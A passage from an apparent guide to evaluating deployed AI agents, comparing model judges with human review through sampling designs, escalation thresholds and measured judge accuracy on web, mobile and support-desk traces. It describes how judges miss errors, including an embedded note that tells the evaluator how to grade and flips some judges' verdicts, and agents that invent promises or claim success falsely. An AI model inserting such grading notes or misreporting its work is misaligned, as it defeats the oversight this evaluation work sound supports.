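People who read a random sample also find kinds of failure that nobody told a judge to look for. In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar call this work error analysis and consider it the most important part of testing an AI product. Someone who knows the customers' needs reads traces and writes a note about anything that seems wrong. They then group similar notes and count how often each problem occurs.

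Husain and Shankar advise against writing a detailed checklist first, because reviewers who focus on it can miss everything else. In one of their examples, a support agent passes refund requests to a human colleague, as the policy requires. The team might have to read some of the conversations to realise that customers find the process frustrating. In another, an agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because it has no way to look one up. A judge that checks whether the agent's statements are true would pass that message.

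A language model can help with this work, but Husain and Shankar recommend that a person read at least the first 30 traces without its suggestions, which could bias the reader. A model may also group problems too broadly. For example, if it puts complaints about "lag" under general performance issues, the team may not notice that many customers are complaining about slow replies.

The traces people review should include some random ones, even when the team has other ways to find errors. A classifier tends to flag the kinds of problems it was built to find, and customers don't report every problem. Husain and Shankar recommend reading at least 100 fresh traces in each review cycle, typically every two to four weeks. Their advice is based on experience with companies and students rather than on an experiment. The case for random traces doesn't depend on an experiment, though, because any other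 way of choosing traces can exclude a kind of failure that nobody has thought of.

They suggest continuing the initial reading until new traces stop revealing new kinds of failure. A kind that affects 3% of outputs has about a 95% chance of appearing in 100 random traces, but one that affects 0.1% has only about a 10% chance. By the rule of three, if the shop's reviewers read another 100 random traces and find nothing new, the kinds they haven't seen could still affect almost 3% of outputs, more than half of the agent's errors. Once reviewers have described a new kind of failure, the shop can write a check for it in code or instruct a judge to look for it in every output.

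## The case for a judge on everything and people on a chosen sample

The shop can also combine the two methods. The judge grades every output, and people decide the cases it flags or is uncertain about and review a random share of the outputs it passed. Sending an output to a person because the judge flagged it or was uncertain is called escalation.

Some companies already work this way. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams that build agents and surveyed many more people online. Among the 31 respondents with deployed agents who said how they evaluate them, 74% used human review, 52% used a model judge and 39% used both. In the interviews, every team with a judge also had people check outputs. The judge gave each response a confidence score, experts received the low-confidence cases, and the team reviewed a random share of the high-confidence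 ones. One of the two example teams has an agent that prepares insurance approvals for clinicians. Without such checks, that team would learn about mistakes only when an approval was delayed or money was lost.

The percentages are rough. The 39% is 12 of 31 people, which would give a 95% interval of 24% to 56% if they were a random sample. They probably weren't, since Pan and colleagues say respondents likely came disproportionately from their own professional networks. The data also date from April to November 2025. "Human review" includes engineers who approve each action before the agent takes it, which differs from reviewing a sample afterwards. The interviews are better evidence that teams combine the two methods than that the combination works.

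### Why reviewing the flags isn't enough

Most of the errors are in the outputs the judge flags, but people who review only those outputs, even all of them, learn nothing about the errors the judge missed. The flags could be exactly the same whether it missed 100 errors or 1,000.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for the range of error rates that are possible given a set of labels, without assuming anything about the unreviewed outputs. The range runs from the error rate if all the unreviewed outputs are correct to the rate if they are all wrong. For the shop, the 400 confirmed errors prove only that the error rate is between 4% and 90.5%. Reviewing the same flags more carefully wouldn't narrow that range.

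The trend in confirmed errors can also mislead. Suppose reviewers confirm 400 errors a day in March and 300 in April. The agent may have improved, or the judge may have begun to miss more errors. Medical researchers face the same problem, called verification bias, when only patients who test positive get the examination that would settle the diagnosis.

### Two random samples instead of one

The remedy is to sample flagged and passed outputs separately, just as the shop could sample large refunds and ordinary requests at different rates. The estimate is then:

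error rate = (share flagged × error rate among flagged) + (share passed × error rate among passed)

Suppose people at the shop review 80 flagged outputs and find 24 errors (30%), then review 120 passed outputs and find one (0.8%). Flagged outputs make up 13.5% of the day's outputs, and passed outputs make up 86.5%. Weighting each error rate by its group's share gives an estimated overall error rate of 4.05% plus 0.72%, or about 4.8%. Dividing 25 errors by 200 reviews would give 12.5%, which is far too high because flagged outputs make up 40% of the reviews.

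The standard error combines the uncertainty of the two samples. With *W* for a group's share of all outputs, *p* for its error rate and *n* for the number of reviews, it is:

standard error = √[*W*₁² × *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *W*₂² × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂]

At the shop's true rates, this comes to 1.1 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample of 200. A simple random sample would need about 400 reviews to be as precise. The reviewers also see about 25 errors a day instead of 10, which gives them more to learn from and repair.

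Splitting the 200 reviews into 80 and 120 gives the most precise estimate. The split follows a rule named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, which makes the number of reviews in each group proportional to the group's size multiplied by √[*p*(1 − *p*)], where *p* is the group's error rate. The square root measures how mixed the group is. Flagged outputs are a small group with many errors and many false alarms. Passed outputs are nearly all correct, but there are so many that a small mistake in estimating their error rate matters.

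| Flagged outputs reviewed | Passed outputs reviewed | Errors the reviewers see | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 173 | 10 | 1.4 points |
| 80 | 120 | 25 | 1.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 31 | 1.1 points |
| 180 | 20 | 54 | 2.1 points |
| 200 | 0 | 59 | no estimate possible |

The first row divides the sample between the groups in proportion to their sizes. The exact split isn't critical, since reviewing 100 outputs from each group does almost as well as the best split. But with only 20 passed outputs in the sample, the estimate is worse than one from a simple random sample. Each miss the reviewers find then counts as about 430 outputs. On four days out of five they would find none and put the error rate near 4%, and on most other days the estimate would jump to about 8%.

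If people review every flagged output so that the shop can fix the errors, there is no uncertainty left about the flagged group. With 120 passed outputs also reviewed, the standard error falls to 0.84 points. That is a small gain in precision for 1,270 extra reviews, so they are worth doing only for the errors people find. For measuring the error rate, the next review should be of a passed output.

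The reviewers can expect only 1.4 misses among the 120 passed outputs they check each day, and on about a quarter of days they will find none. The estimated error rate and its standard error would then both be zero, although by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 2.5%, or about 216 misses across all the passed outputs. Combining a week's reviews is better, because they would contain about ten misses and bring the standard error down to 0.4 points.

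These estimates don't require a good judge, or even one whose error rates are known. The judge only sorts outputs into groups, and people measure the error rate in each group. This is useful because, as *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) argues, a judge's error rates can depend on the traces it reads, so a company generally can't apply rates measured on one agent to another. The paper likewise recommends auditing a random sample drawn with known probabilities, though its full procedure had not yet been run with live judges.

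### How many groups

The shop could also divide its outputs by a confidence score. Choi and colleagues tested this using the confidence that models reported in their own answers to multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were known, so the researchers could simulate human review by revealing only some of them. They repeated each simulation 5,000 times.

The models' confidence was often far too high. On one benchmark with images, average confidence exceeded actual accuracy by almost 60 percentage points. The estimates were still right on average, because confidence only determined how the outputs were grouped. If outputs in the 95% confidence group are right only 60% of the time, reviewers will discover this when they check outputs from that group.

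Precision depended on how the researchers divided the reviews among confidence groups. GPT-5.5 answered 80.5% of 8,000 questions correctly. With 200 reviews, the typical error in estimating that rate was 4.6 points when every group received the same number of reviews, and 2.5 points when larger groups received more. A simple random sample of 200 would typically be off by about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than not grouping. Most answers fell into a few large groups, but the equal split used many reviews on tiny ones. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) avoids this by setting the boundaries so that each group contains the same number of outputs.

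Even the better allocation saved fairly little here, far less than in the shop's example. Grouping helps when the groups have very different error rates. The shop's flagged outputs are wrong about 26 times as often as its passed ones, but a model's confidence in its own answer usually separates right answers from wrong ones much less well.

### Giving each output its own chance of review

A team can extend this idea by giving each output its own probability of human review. The team must know every probability, and none can be zero. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues worked out which probabilities give the most precise estimate for a fixed budget in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025).

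Their estimate starts from a rating by the judge for every output, for example 1 for wrong and 0 for correct. If a person reviews the output, the estimate also includes the difference between the human label and the rating, divided by the chance of review:

contribution of a reviewed output = rating + (human label − rating) ÷ chance of review

An output that nobody reviews contributes only the judge's rating to the estimate of the error rate. If a reviewer finds an error in a passed output that had a 1 in 72 chance of review, that output contributes 72 errors, because on average 71 similar misses went unreviewed. The average of all contributions is an unbiased estimate of the error rate, however poor the judge's ratings are.

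The best probability of having a person review an output is proportional to the square root of the judge's expected squared error on that output. If this error is large enough, a person always reviews the output. If the judge is equally likely to be wrong on every output, each has the same chance of review, and the method becomes ordinary random sampling.

The ratings affect precision even though they don't bias the result. If the shop rates every flag as 1, the rating is far too high for the 70% of flags that are false alarms. It could instead rate flags at 0.30 and passes at 0.012, the shares of each that reviewers have found to be wrong. The rule then makes a flagged output 4.3 times as likely to be reviewed as a passed one, which gives the same 80 and 120 split as before. With ratings of 1 and 0, the best choice of 200 reviews would give a standard error of 1.4 points instead of 1.1.

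To do better than that split, the shop must know where within each group the judge makes its mistakes. It might find, for instance, that the judge is reliable on late deliveries and poor on exchanges. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly concludes that varying the share of human reviews saves most when the judge predicts human ratings well in some respects and badly in others.

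At the start, though, the shop doesn't know where the judge is weak. The best chances of selecting each output for human review depend on the judge's error rates, which the shop can learn only from human labels. Angelopoulos and colleagues call this a cold start. A sensible way to begin is to give every output within a group the same chance, then adjust the chances after a few weeks of reviews.

A chosen sample can sometimes give a more accurate estimate than a random one. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) estimates how closely a judge's scores follow human scores. It draws 20 random sets of outputs and measures how well the judge's scores agree with those of several other models in each set. People then label the set where this agreement is closest to the agreement on all outputs. Across 15 datasets, the average error was 18.7% lower than with a single random set.

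But the result is no longer unbiased, and the method relies on other models to show which set is typical. If every model misses the same false claims about refunds, a set with too few of those claims could still look typical. Unell and colleagues also estimated correlations between scores, not error rates. For the shop's main figure, it seems safer to keep each output's chance of review known, particularly since the judge's verdicts already double the value of each review.

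### Escalation with a guarantee

After estimating the error rate, the shop still has to decide which verdicts to accept without a person's review. In many systems, people set a confidence threshold by hand. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) sets the threshold so that the accepted verdicts agree with people's at a guaranteed rate.

The user chooses a target, such as 90% agreement, and an acceptable risk of missing it, such as 10%. People then label a calibration set of a few hundred cases that the judge has also graded. The procedure starts with a very high threshold, counts how often people disagree with the verdicts above it, and uses this count to calculate an upper limit for the true rate of disagreement. If the limit is no higher than the 10% disagreement that the target allows, the procedure lowers the threshold and tests again. It keeps the last threshold that met the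 target.

The upper limit protects the user against a lucky calibration set. If 300 verdicts are above the threshold, 30 disagreements would be exactly 10%, but the procedure accepts at most 22. It tests thresholds in a fixed order, from the highest down, so testing many of them doesn't add to the risk.

Jung and colleagues tested this on human preferences between two summaries. A cheap model judged first, a stronger one took over if the first wasn't confident enough, and GPT-4 was the last resort. The accepted verdicts met the 90% target in 90.8% of 1,000 runs, each using a random division of the data with 500 labelled cases for calibration. Accepting GPT-4's verdicts whenever its confidence was at least 90% met the target in only 42% of runs. Choosing a threshold for GPT-4 that looked good enough on the calibration set, without the upper limit, met it in 47.5%.

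To meet the guarantee, the three models together judged only 55.7% of the comparisons and left the rest undecided. If the shop's judge left the same share undecided, people would have more than 4,400 outputs to review every day. Coverage was higher, at 79.1%, for ordinary chatbot conversations with a target of 80% agreement. Both tests concern preferences and used models that are now old, so neither predicts coverage on an agent's traces.

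Agreement is also the wrong thing for a company like the shop to guarantee. Since 95% of the outputs are correct, a judge that passes everything would agree with people 95% of the time and meet a 90% target without finding a single error. The shop should set the target for passed outputs alone, for example that no more than 1% of those it accepts without review are wrong. To show this with the same 10% risk, it would need at least 230 labelled passed outputs with no errors. The shop's current judge wouldn't qualify because 1.2% of the outputs it passes are wrong, so people would have to review some of those as well.

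Even then, the guarantee holds only for new outputs from the same mix as the calibration set, and only on average. If gift cards are rare, a judge could be wrong about every one of them and still meet the target by being right about nearly all ordinary refunds.

### When the judge is confident and wrong

Escalating the judge's least confident verdicts works only if the judge is less confident when it is wrong. The simplest way to measure confidence is to ask the judge for a number. Jung and colleagues found that for GPT-4 this number was barely better than chance at separating verdicts that people agreed with from the others. They roughly halved the gap between confidence and actual agreement by showing the model examples of several people's past choices, one person at a time, and averaging the verdicts it then gave.

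Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, compared three ways of choosing texts for people to label. People labelled a random sample, the texts on which the model stated the lowest confidence, or the texts where a second, trained model predicted mistakes. The study repeated 37 labelling tasks from social science, such as classifying the position a tweet takes, with 18 models, and checked whether the models' labels led to the same conclusions as human labels about differences between groups of texts. The choice among the three ways of selecting texts had "minimal impact".

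This doesn't contradict the gain in the shop's example. The shop groups outputs by verdict, which separates wrong outputs from correct ones quite well, while Baumann and colleagues relied on stated confidence, which they found poorly calibrated. Their low-confidence method also selected only the texts with the lowest confidence, so mistakes made with high confidence had no chance of being selected, and weighting couldn't make up for their absence. They were also testing for differences between groups, where a more precise overall rate may not help much. Still, their result is a good reason not to expect much from a confidence score until the shop has tested it against a random sample.

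How the human labels were used mattered much more. With 100 human labels and no model labels, the analysis found a difference that wasn't there in about 10% of cases. When human labels replaced the model's on the reviewed texts and the model's labels were kept for the rest, this happened in 30% to 40% of cases. At the shop, the same shortcut would mean correcting the verdicts on the 200 reviewed outputs and then counting every output still marked as wrong. The count would be about 1,295, an error rate of 13%, because it would still include the false alarms among the unreviewed outputs. Statistical corrections can fix this, but in the study they often made real differences harder to detect.

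Those models went up to GPT-4o, but a later experiment suggests that newer ones can also report confidence that doesn't match their accuracy. In *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (August 2026), Lail asked a GPT-5.6 model to predict how 500 three-sided dice would fall, based on descriptions of varying detail. When the description didn't mention a die's bias, the model's average stated confidence was 91 out of 100. When it mentioned only that the die was weighted, average confidence fell to 0.4, although the predictions were about equally far off. With a detailed description, the predictions were almost perfect, but average confidence was only 15. Sending the low-confidence cases to people would have been no better than choosing cases at random.

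A case can be uncertain because experts disagree about it or because the judge model can't predict their verdict. Suppose the shop's policy allows returns of "unused" goods and a customer has tried on a pair of shoes. If reviewers disagree about whether the shoes are still unused, more labels will only confirm the disagreement, and the shop needs to clarify its policy. If the judge's examples include no gift cards, a few labels on gift card cases could help a lot.

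Lail built a model to separate the two and tested it on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people. When a tenth of the pairs were sent for more labels, choosing those where the judge's ignorance seemed greatest removed 15.0 units of error. Choosing by total uncertainty removed 8.2, about the same as a random choice. Choosing the pairs with the fewest labels so far removed 14.3, which is too close to 15.0 to show which method is better. The shop could try this simpler rule first, by sending people the types of request they have labelled least.

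A confidently wrong judge affects the parts of a combined scheme differently. Suppose the shop sends reviewers the 865 passed outputs with the lowest confidence, a tenth of the total. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, reviewers will find about 10 of the 100 misses. If the judge is especially confident about its misses, perhaps because the agent's closing message sounds certain, they may find none. Adding reviewers for low-confidence outputs would then help little.

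A threshold set with human labels handles the judge's confident mistakes better, provided the calibration set contains them. Disagreements between the judge and the human labels then raise the threshold until the remaining verdicts meet the target. If no threshold meets it, people have to review everything. The threshold does not catch a kind of failure that first appears after calibration.

The random sample of passed outputs is the most reliable, because every output has a chance of review however confident the judge is. Suppose the shop's judge missed all 500 errors and flagged only its usual 950 correct outputs. Reviews of 80 flagged and 120 passed outputs would still estimate the error rate correctly on average, with a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for a simple random sample. Reviewers would see only about seven errors a day, but all would be in outputs the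 judge had passed, so the shop would know within days that the judge was failing.

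## How accurate judges are on the work of agents

The rates for the shop's judge, which flags 80% of wrong outputs and 10% of correct ones, are assumptions made for the example. Researchers have measured the accuracy of real judges on agents' traces by comparing the judges' verdicts with labels from people or, in one study, with errors that a program had planted.

### Web agents

Lù and colleagues had six experts label 1,302 traces of web agents doing tasks such as finding a phone on a marketplace and posting an offer to the seller. The experts could open the website when the screenshots didn't show whether a run had succeeded. Most of the model judges received the goal, the agent's actions and reasoning, and the final page, either as a screenshot or as an accessibility tree, which lists the page's elements as text.

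In April 2025, none of the 12 judges reached a precision of 70%, so more than 30% of the runs each judge accepted had failed. Recall was between 72% and 90%, so the judges flagged 10% to 29% of the successful runs. The share of failures they caught depends on how many runs succeeded. If 32% succeeded, as in a later sample from the same benchmark, the judges caught about 65% to 84% of the failures.

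The later sample is the 292 runs that newer judges graded in *To Jev or Not to Jev*. Four of the judges were generative judges, which are ordinary language models: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, with and without reasoning. The others were decision models, which return a probability for a question without writing any text. The table shows detection and false-alarm rates, calculated from the published precision and recall, and applies them to the shop's 500 wrong and 9,500 correct outputs a day.

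| Judge | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Errors found at the shop | False alarms at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2025, if 32% of runs succeeded) | 83% | 17% | 415 | 1,600 |
| Kev-4B, a small decision model | 78% | 12% | 390 | 1,140 |
| pplx-decider, a larger decision model | 90% | 29% | 450 | 2,800 |
| Jev, a decision model | 96% | 47% | 480 | 4,400 |
| The four generative judges | 91–98% | 35–65% | 455–490 | 3,300–6,200 |

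The shop's invented judge is therefore about as good as Kev-4B. The newest generative judges are much stricter and let very few failures through, but they would also flag thousands of correct outputs a day for people at the shop to review.

Much of this strictness comes from the threshold. Each judge gave a probability that the run had succeeded, and the test flagged any run below 50%. Lowering that threshold would produce fewer false alarms and more missed errors. A fairer comparison is how often a judge scores a random successful run above a random failed one. This was 93% for Opus, 92% for pplx-decider and for GPT-5.6 with reasoning, and 89% for Kev-4B. Kev-4B's apparently good balance in the table came from a more lenient threshold. When its threshold was raised until its precision matched that of GPT-5.6 with reasoning, its false-alarm rate rose from 12% to 71%.

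The judges in the retest also saw no screenshots and at most 12,000 characters of the final page. If a purchase confirmation was further down, a careful judge would have had reason to reject the run. It isn't clear how many of the false alarms this explains.

All of these judges were poor at noticing side effects, such as an agent buying products nobody asked for. When Lù and colleagues tested GPT-4o mini with different views of the final page, only about 7% of its warnings about side effects were correct. The newer judges also did badly, although the sample contained only 19 runs with side effects. The judges were much better at recognising when an agent was repeating itself. A shop that wants to catch unrequested changes to orders would do better to check the database.

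### Mobile agents

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, tested judges on traces of 931 runs in which agents operated Android phones. Two to four graduate students labelled each run and settled disagreements by discussion, which gave 492 successes and 439 failures. Wang and colleagues combined six judging methods with five language models, and the resulting 30 judges agreed with the final labels on 76% to 91% of the runs.

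Judges with the same 91% accuracy can make quite different kinds of mistakes. The best judge made about 85 mistakes. If all were missed failures, it caught 81% of the failures and raised no false alarms. If all were false alarms, it caught every failure but also flagged 17% of the successes. Wang and colleagues found that, in the cases nearly every method got wrong, one language model tended to reject successful runs and another tended to accept failed ones.

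The most accurate judge was also the simplest. It received the task, the list of actions and up to 48 screenshots spread evenly over the run. More elaborate methods, such as one that first divides the task into necessary sub-goals, didn't consistently do better. Using a different language model with the same method changed accuracy by 6 to 10 points.

Of the measures Wang and colleagues compared, balanced accuracy best predicted whether a judge could estimate an agent's success rate. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of failures the judge rejects and the share of successes it accepts. Precision had no clear relationship with the quality of the estimate. A judge that accepts only the most obvious successes can have high precision while making the agent look much worse than it is. Lù and colleagues chose precision because they had training in mind, where including a failed run does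 more harm than discarding a good one. The shop has different needs, so it shouldn't choose its judge by precision alone.

### Why one study found 97% agreement

*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher agreement. The benchmark tests whether phone assistants can carry out vague requests, such as booking "my usual restaurant", in simulated iPhone apps. Two people each labelled 50 runs, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, agreed with their label on whether the assistant had succeeded in 97 of the 100 runs.

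With so few runs, the 95% interval around the judge's 97% agreement extends from 91.5% to 99.0%, so the judge may be only a little better than the best mobile judge. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.94. Together with 97% agreement, this implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the runs, as it would if successes and failures were roughly equal in number. The judge therefore couldn't have scored this well by giving nearly every run the same verdict. Even if all three disagreements were missed failures, it would have caught about 94% of the failures.

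The retest on web traces used similarly recent models, and their agreement with the experts was between 76% and 87%. A better language model therefore can't be the whole explanation.

The most important difference is probably that Ning and colleagues gave the judge the answers, while a web judge had to work out what a successful run would look like. In one of their tasks, the user asks for a table at a Japanese restaurant without giving a time or the number of guests. The judge's instructions included the intended values, 7:30 p.m. and three people, along with a profile of the user's habits, so the judge only had to compare these with what the agent booked.

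*To Jev or Not to Jev* measured the effect of a reference answer, but on pairs of chatbot answers rather than traces. Its 14 decision models picked the correct answer in 67% to 85% of cases without a reference, and in 82% to 93% with a short reference answer written by GPT-5.6. References work best when there is one checkable answer. On a broader test that included requests with detailed formatting instructions, a reference reduced the best decision model's accuracy from 87% to 82%.

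The people and the judge in Ning's study also applied the same rubric, a list of about five criteria per task. This leaves less room for disagreement than asking whether a run succeeded. But agreement doesn't show that the run served the user, since both could pass a run that failed in a way the rubric didn't mention. The judge saw a screenshot of every step. Before anyone ran the benchmark, reviewers cut 188 candidate tasks to 130 and corrected those with unclear outcomes. No experiment has varied these features one at a time on agent traces, so their separate effects are unknown.

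Nobody writes a rubric with the right answers for each of the shop's 10,000 daily requests. But for an ordinary refund, most of the answers are in the shop's records, including the price paid, the delivery date and the policy for that product. The shop could write one rubric for each type of request and have a program fill in the values. The judge's work would then be more like Ning's test. This wouldn't help with requests where the hard part is knowing what the customer wanted.

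### Planted errors

Human labels can be wrong, so in a study that relies on them, it isn't always clear whether the judge or the labeller made a mistake. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) avoided this problem by using a program to plant the errors.

The test uses a simulated support desk similar to the shop's. The procedure is to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check that the customer is eligible, refund the authorised amount or pass the case to a person, and write a reply. A script that always follows the procedure produced 100 clean runs. A program then took clean runs, changed one step in each and replayed the edited run, so that the tools returned real results. This gave 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six kinds of error. The correct run that a faulty run came from is called its clean parent.

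Four kinds of error left the reply to the customer exactly as it was:

- the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy
- it asked for the policy on a product that doesn't exist
- it paid a refund without checking eligibility
- it refunded an unauthorised amount

In the other two kinds, the agent either stopped early and sent a holding message, or completed the work but added an invented promise to its reply.

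One judge, built on the open model Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters, read only the customer's request and the agent's reply. It flagged between 34% and 76% of the runs for each of the four hidden errors, but it flagged the clean parents just as often. It couldn't have caught any of the errors, because the text it read was identical to the text from the clean parent. Without that comparison, the flag rates would suggest that it caught about half of them.

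The figures differed between kinds of error because the judge tended to flag certain kinds of request even when the run was clean. It flagged 13 of 17 clean runs with a full-price refund, 10 of 17 with a restocking fee and 10 of 16 where the order had already been refunded, but none of the other 50. Errors such as refunding the wrong amount can occur only where a refund is due, and the judge appeared to detect these best because it flagged so many refunds anyway.

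### Comparing each error with its clean parent

Mohammadi's remedy is a measure called paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

The result is 1 if the judge flags every faulty run and none of the parents. It is 0 if the planted errors make no difference to how often the judge flags a run. Mohammadi compared the reply-only judge with others that saw the whole trace:

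| Judge | Faulty runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Paired discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B model, request and reply only | 61% | 33% | 0.16 |
| 14B model, told to check each step | 86% | 0% | 0.83 |
| Majority of three verdicts from the same model | 84% | 1% | 0.81 |
| 8B model, told to check each step | 99% | 100% | −0.01 |
| Eight rules written in code | 67% | 0% | 0.60 |

The 8B judge, built on Llama 3.1, caught 99% of the errors by flagging 397 of the 400 runs.

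Subtracting the overall false-alarm rate from the detection rate doesn't fully correct for a judge's tendency to flag clean runs. For the reply-only judge, the subtraction gives a discrimination of 0.28 (61% minus 33%), but comparing each faulty run with its own parent gives 0.16. The first figure is higher because the faulty runs included more of the requests that the judge tended to flag, and only the paired comparison removes that advantage.

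The same thing could happen at the shop. Suppose exchanges make up 1,000 of the 10,000 daily outputs but contain half of the 500 errors. A judge that can't recognise errors flags 60% of exchanges and 5% of other outputs, regardless of whether they are correct. It would detect 32.5% of errors with a false-alarm rate of about 9%, so it would seem weak but useful. About 15% of the outputs it flagged would contain errors, three times the overall rate. But the judge would only have identified a risky type of request, and the shop could get the same benefit without a judge by sending randomly chosen exchanges to reviewers.

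A company can use the paired test on its own agent. It takes real outputs that reviewers have confirmed as correct, copies them, plants one error in each copy and has the judge grade both versions. Someone also checks whether each error appears in the text the judge receives. If it doesn't, the judge can't catch it, and any flags are due to something else. At the shop's prices, grading 500 such pairs would cost $20, not counting the time spent planting the errors.

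The 14B judge that checked each step flagged none of 100 clean runs, but its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At the shop, that rate would mean 342 false alarms a day alongside 428 errors found. Mohammadi calculates that if 5% of runs were faulty, the share of flags that were correct could be anywhere from 55% to 100%.

### What the judge sees and what it is asked

When told to check each step, the 14B model flagged all 200 hidden errors and none of the clean runs. The reply-only judge used the same model, so the improvement came from seeing the steps, the instruction to check them, or both. Mohammadi separated the two effects by testing all four combinations. The table gives the paired discrimination on the hidden errors.

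| | Asked to judge the reply | Asked to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Sees request and reply | 0 | about 0 |
| Sees every step | 0.69 | 1.00 |

Whatever its instructions, the judge needed to see the agent's steps to catch the errors. When it could see them, the instructions affected only how well it caught the less obvious errors. It still flagged every refund that was unauthorised or made without the eligibility check when it was asked about the reply. With those instructions, it caught 32 of the 50 cases where the agent requested the policy for a nonexistent product, and only 6 of the 50 where the agent looked up the order again instead of reading the policy.

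These runs used a newer version of the software that serves the model. Although the model, prompt and traces were the same, the reply-only judge appeared to detect only 20% to 26% of hidden errors, down from 34% to 76%. The step-checking judge repeated its earlier decision on 392 of 400 runs. Trivial changes can evidently alter how often a judge flags outputs when it does so without evidence.

Checking the steps rarely caught errors in the reply itself. The step-checking judge caught only 9 of the 50 invented promises, and 8 of those 9 used the same sentence, an apology with a voucher. In one case the agent told the customer that it had also cancelled a subscription, which no step in the trace mentioned. The judge found all six steps correct and passed the run with a stated confidence of 0.92. In 11 of its 41 misses, the judge mentioned the invented sentence in its explanation and accepted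 it. Invented promises are the same kind of error as the false claims of success that Advani studied. Catching them may require a separate judge that compares each statement in the reply with the records, though Mohammadi didn't test one. The result also comes from four invented sentences and one fairly small model.

Giving a judge more evidence doesn't always make it more accurate. Wang and colleagues found that 16 fairly sharp screenshots led to better verdicts than 192 blurred ones at about the same cost. GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 91.2% with the sharper screenshots and 86.6% with the blurred ones. Adding the text version of each screen barely changed most results. Lù and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini had slightly higher precision with only a screenshot of the final page than with the screenshot and the accessibility tree.

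Small judges have particular trouble with long traces. In *To Jev or Not to Jev*, judges compared two answers based on long documents. Kev-4B's accuracy fell from 78% at about 4,000 tokens (roughly 3,000 words) to 44% at 64,000 tokens, although only nine cases were that long. GPT-5.6 stayed near 81%. A company that uses a small judge should probably show it only the relevant steps, provided that the program selecting them doesn't leave out the ones with the error.

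### Biases in strong judges

A strong model can still be influenced by things that don't affect whether an answer is correct. *To Jev or Not to Jev* tested this by changing the style of one chatbot answer in each pair and checking whether the judge changed its choice.

Adding a made-up book or web reference to the worse answer changed about 30% of the generative judges' verdicts. Opus 5.5 with reasoning was no better than the others. A customer-service agent could similarly cite an invented policy clause to justify a wrong refusal. A judge given the actual policy could look for the clause, but the judges in this test had no way to check the references.

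Tone had a larger effect. When the better answer was rewritten to sound angry, GPT-5.6 with reasoning kept its original choice in only 14% of cases and Opus in 9%. Fearful and sad versions also changed most verdicts. GPT-5.6 and Opus separately checked that the rewritten answers had the same content, and leaving out the doubtful ones hardly changed the results. Some of this may not be bias, because the judges' instructions put correctness first but also mentioned helpfulness, and many people would find an angry answer less helpful. For a judge whose only criterion is whether a refund was correct, any effect of tone would be a mistake.

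Strong judges resisted some other influences. Making the worse answer longer changed at most 6% of the generative judges' verdicts. A note in the answer telling the evaluator how to grade it reversed 0.4% to 2.3% of their correct verdicts, but 77% for a generative model with four billion parameters and 0% to 49% for the decision models. An agent's trace contains the customer's messages, so a customer could insert such a note.

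All these tests required a choice between two answers, while the shop's judge grades one output at a time. A small preference for calm wording can decide a close comparison but may not be enough to turn a clear pass into a flag. The shop can measure the effect by rewriting the closing messages of some labelled outputs, without changing the facts, and counting how many verdicts change.

### When the agent and the judge use the same model

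If the agent misreads a return policy, a judge built on the same model might misread it the same way and pass the output. Such errors would be worse than ordinary misses because they would occur exactly where the agent is weak.

The most direct evidence comes from a small experiment by Mohammadi. Qwen2.5 14B, the model behind most of the judges, handled 60 support requests as the agent. Code found errors in 13 of the runs, and in all 13 the agent had stopped too early. The same model, told to check each step, caught only 6 of these errors, though it caught 44 of the 50 planted early stops in the same round of tests. In all seven runs it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote a reply that sounded as if the request had been resolved.

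This result is consistent with a shared blind spot but doesn't prove one. The 95% interval for 6 out of 13 is wide, from 23% to 71%. The real errors also differed from the planted ones. A planted early stop ended with a holding message, which is easier to recognise than a reply that sounds final. A judge from another developer might have missed the same seven errors. The reply-only judge, also built on Qwen2.5, caught 11 of the 13, but it also flagged 18 of the 47 other runs.

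There is better evidence that repeated verdicts from one model share mistakes. The majority of three verdicts missed 42 of the 50 invented promises, and the model did not flag 32 of them in any of its verdicts. Asking the same model three times costs three times as much and brought no measurable gain in this test.

Ning and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 5 both as the judge and as one of the seven agents. Gemini 3.7 Flash regraded all 910 runs and agreed with Sonnet on 96.4% of them, which makes a general bias towards Claude unlikely. Sonnet could still have been biased towards its own runs. The two judges disagreed on about 33 runs, and if all of these were Sonnet's, they would make up a quarter of its 130 runs. Both judges could also have made the same mistakes.

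Existing data could better show whether a model's errors as a judge overlap with its errors as an agent. In the study by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5-mini and Qwen2.5-VL each served as both agent and judge, and people labelled every run. One could compare how many of GPT-5-mini's failures are caught by GPT-5-mini itself and by the other judges, then do the same for another agent's failures, because some failures are hard for every judge. If GPT-5-mini is relatively worse only on its own failures, the errors overlap. Until somebody does this, using a different developer's model as the judge is a reasonable precaution, but its benefit is unmeasured.

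### Whether the results apply to live traffic

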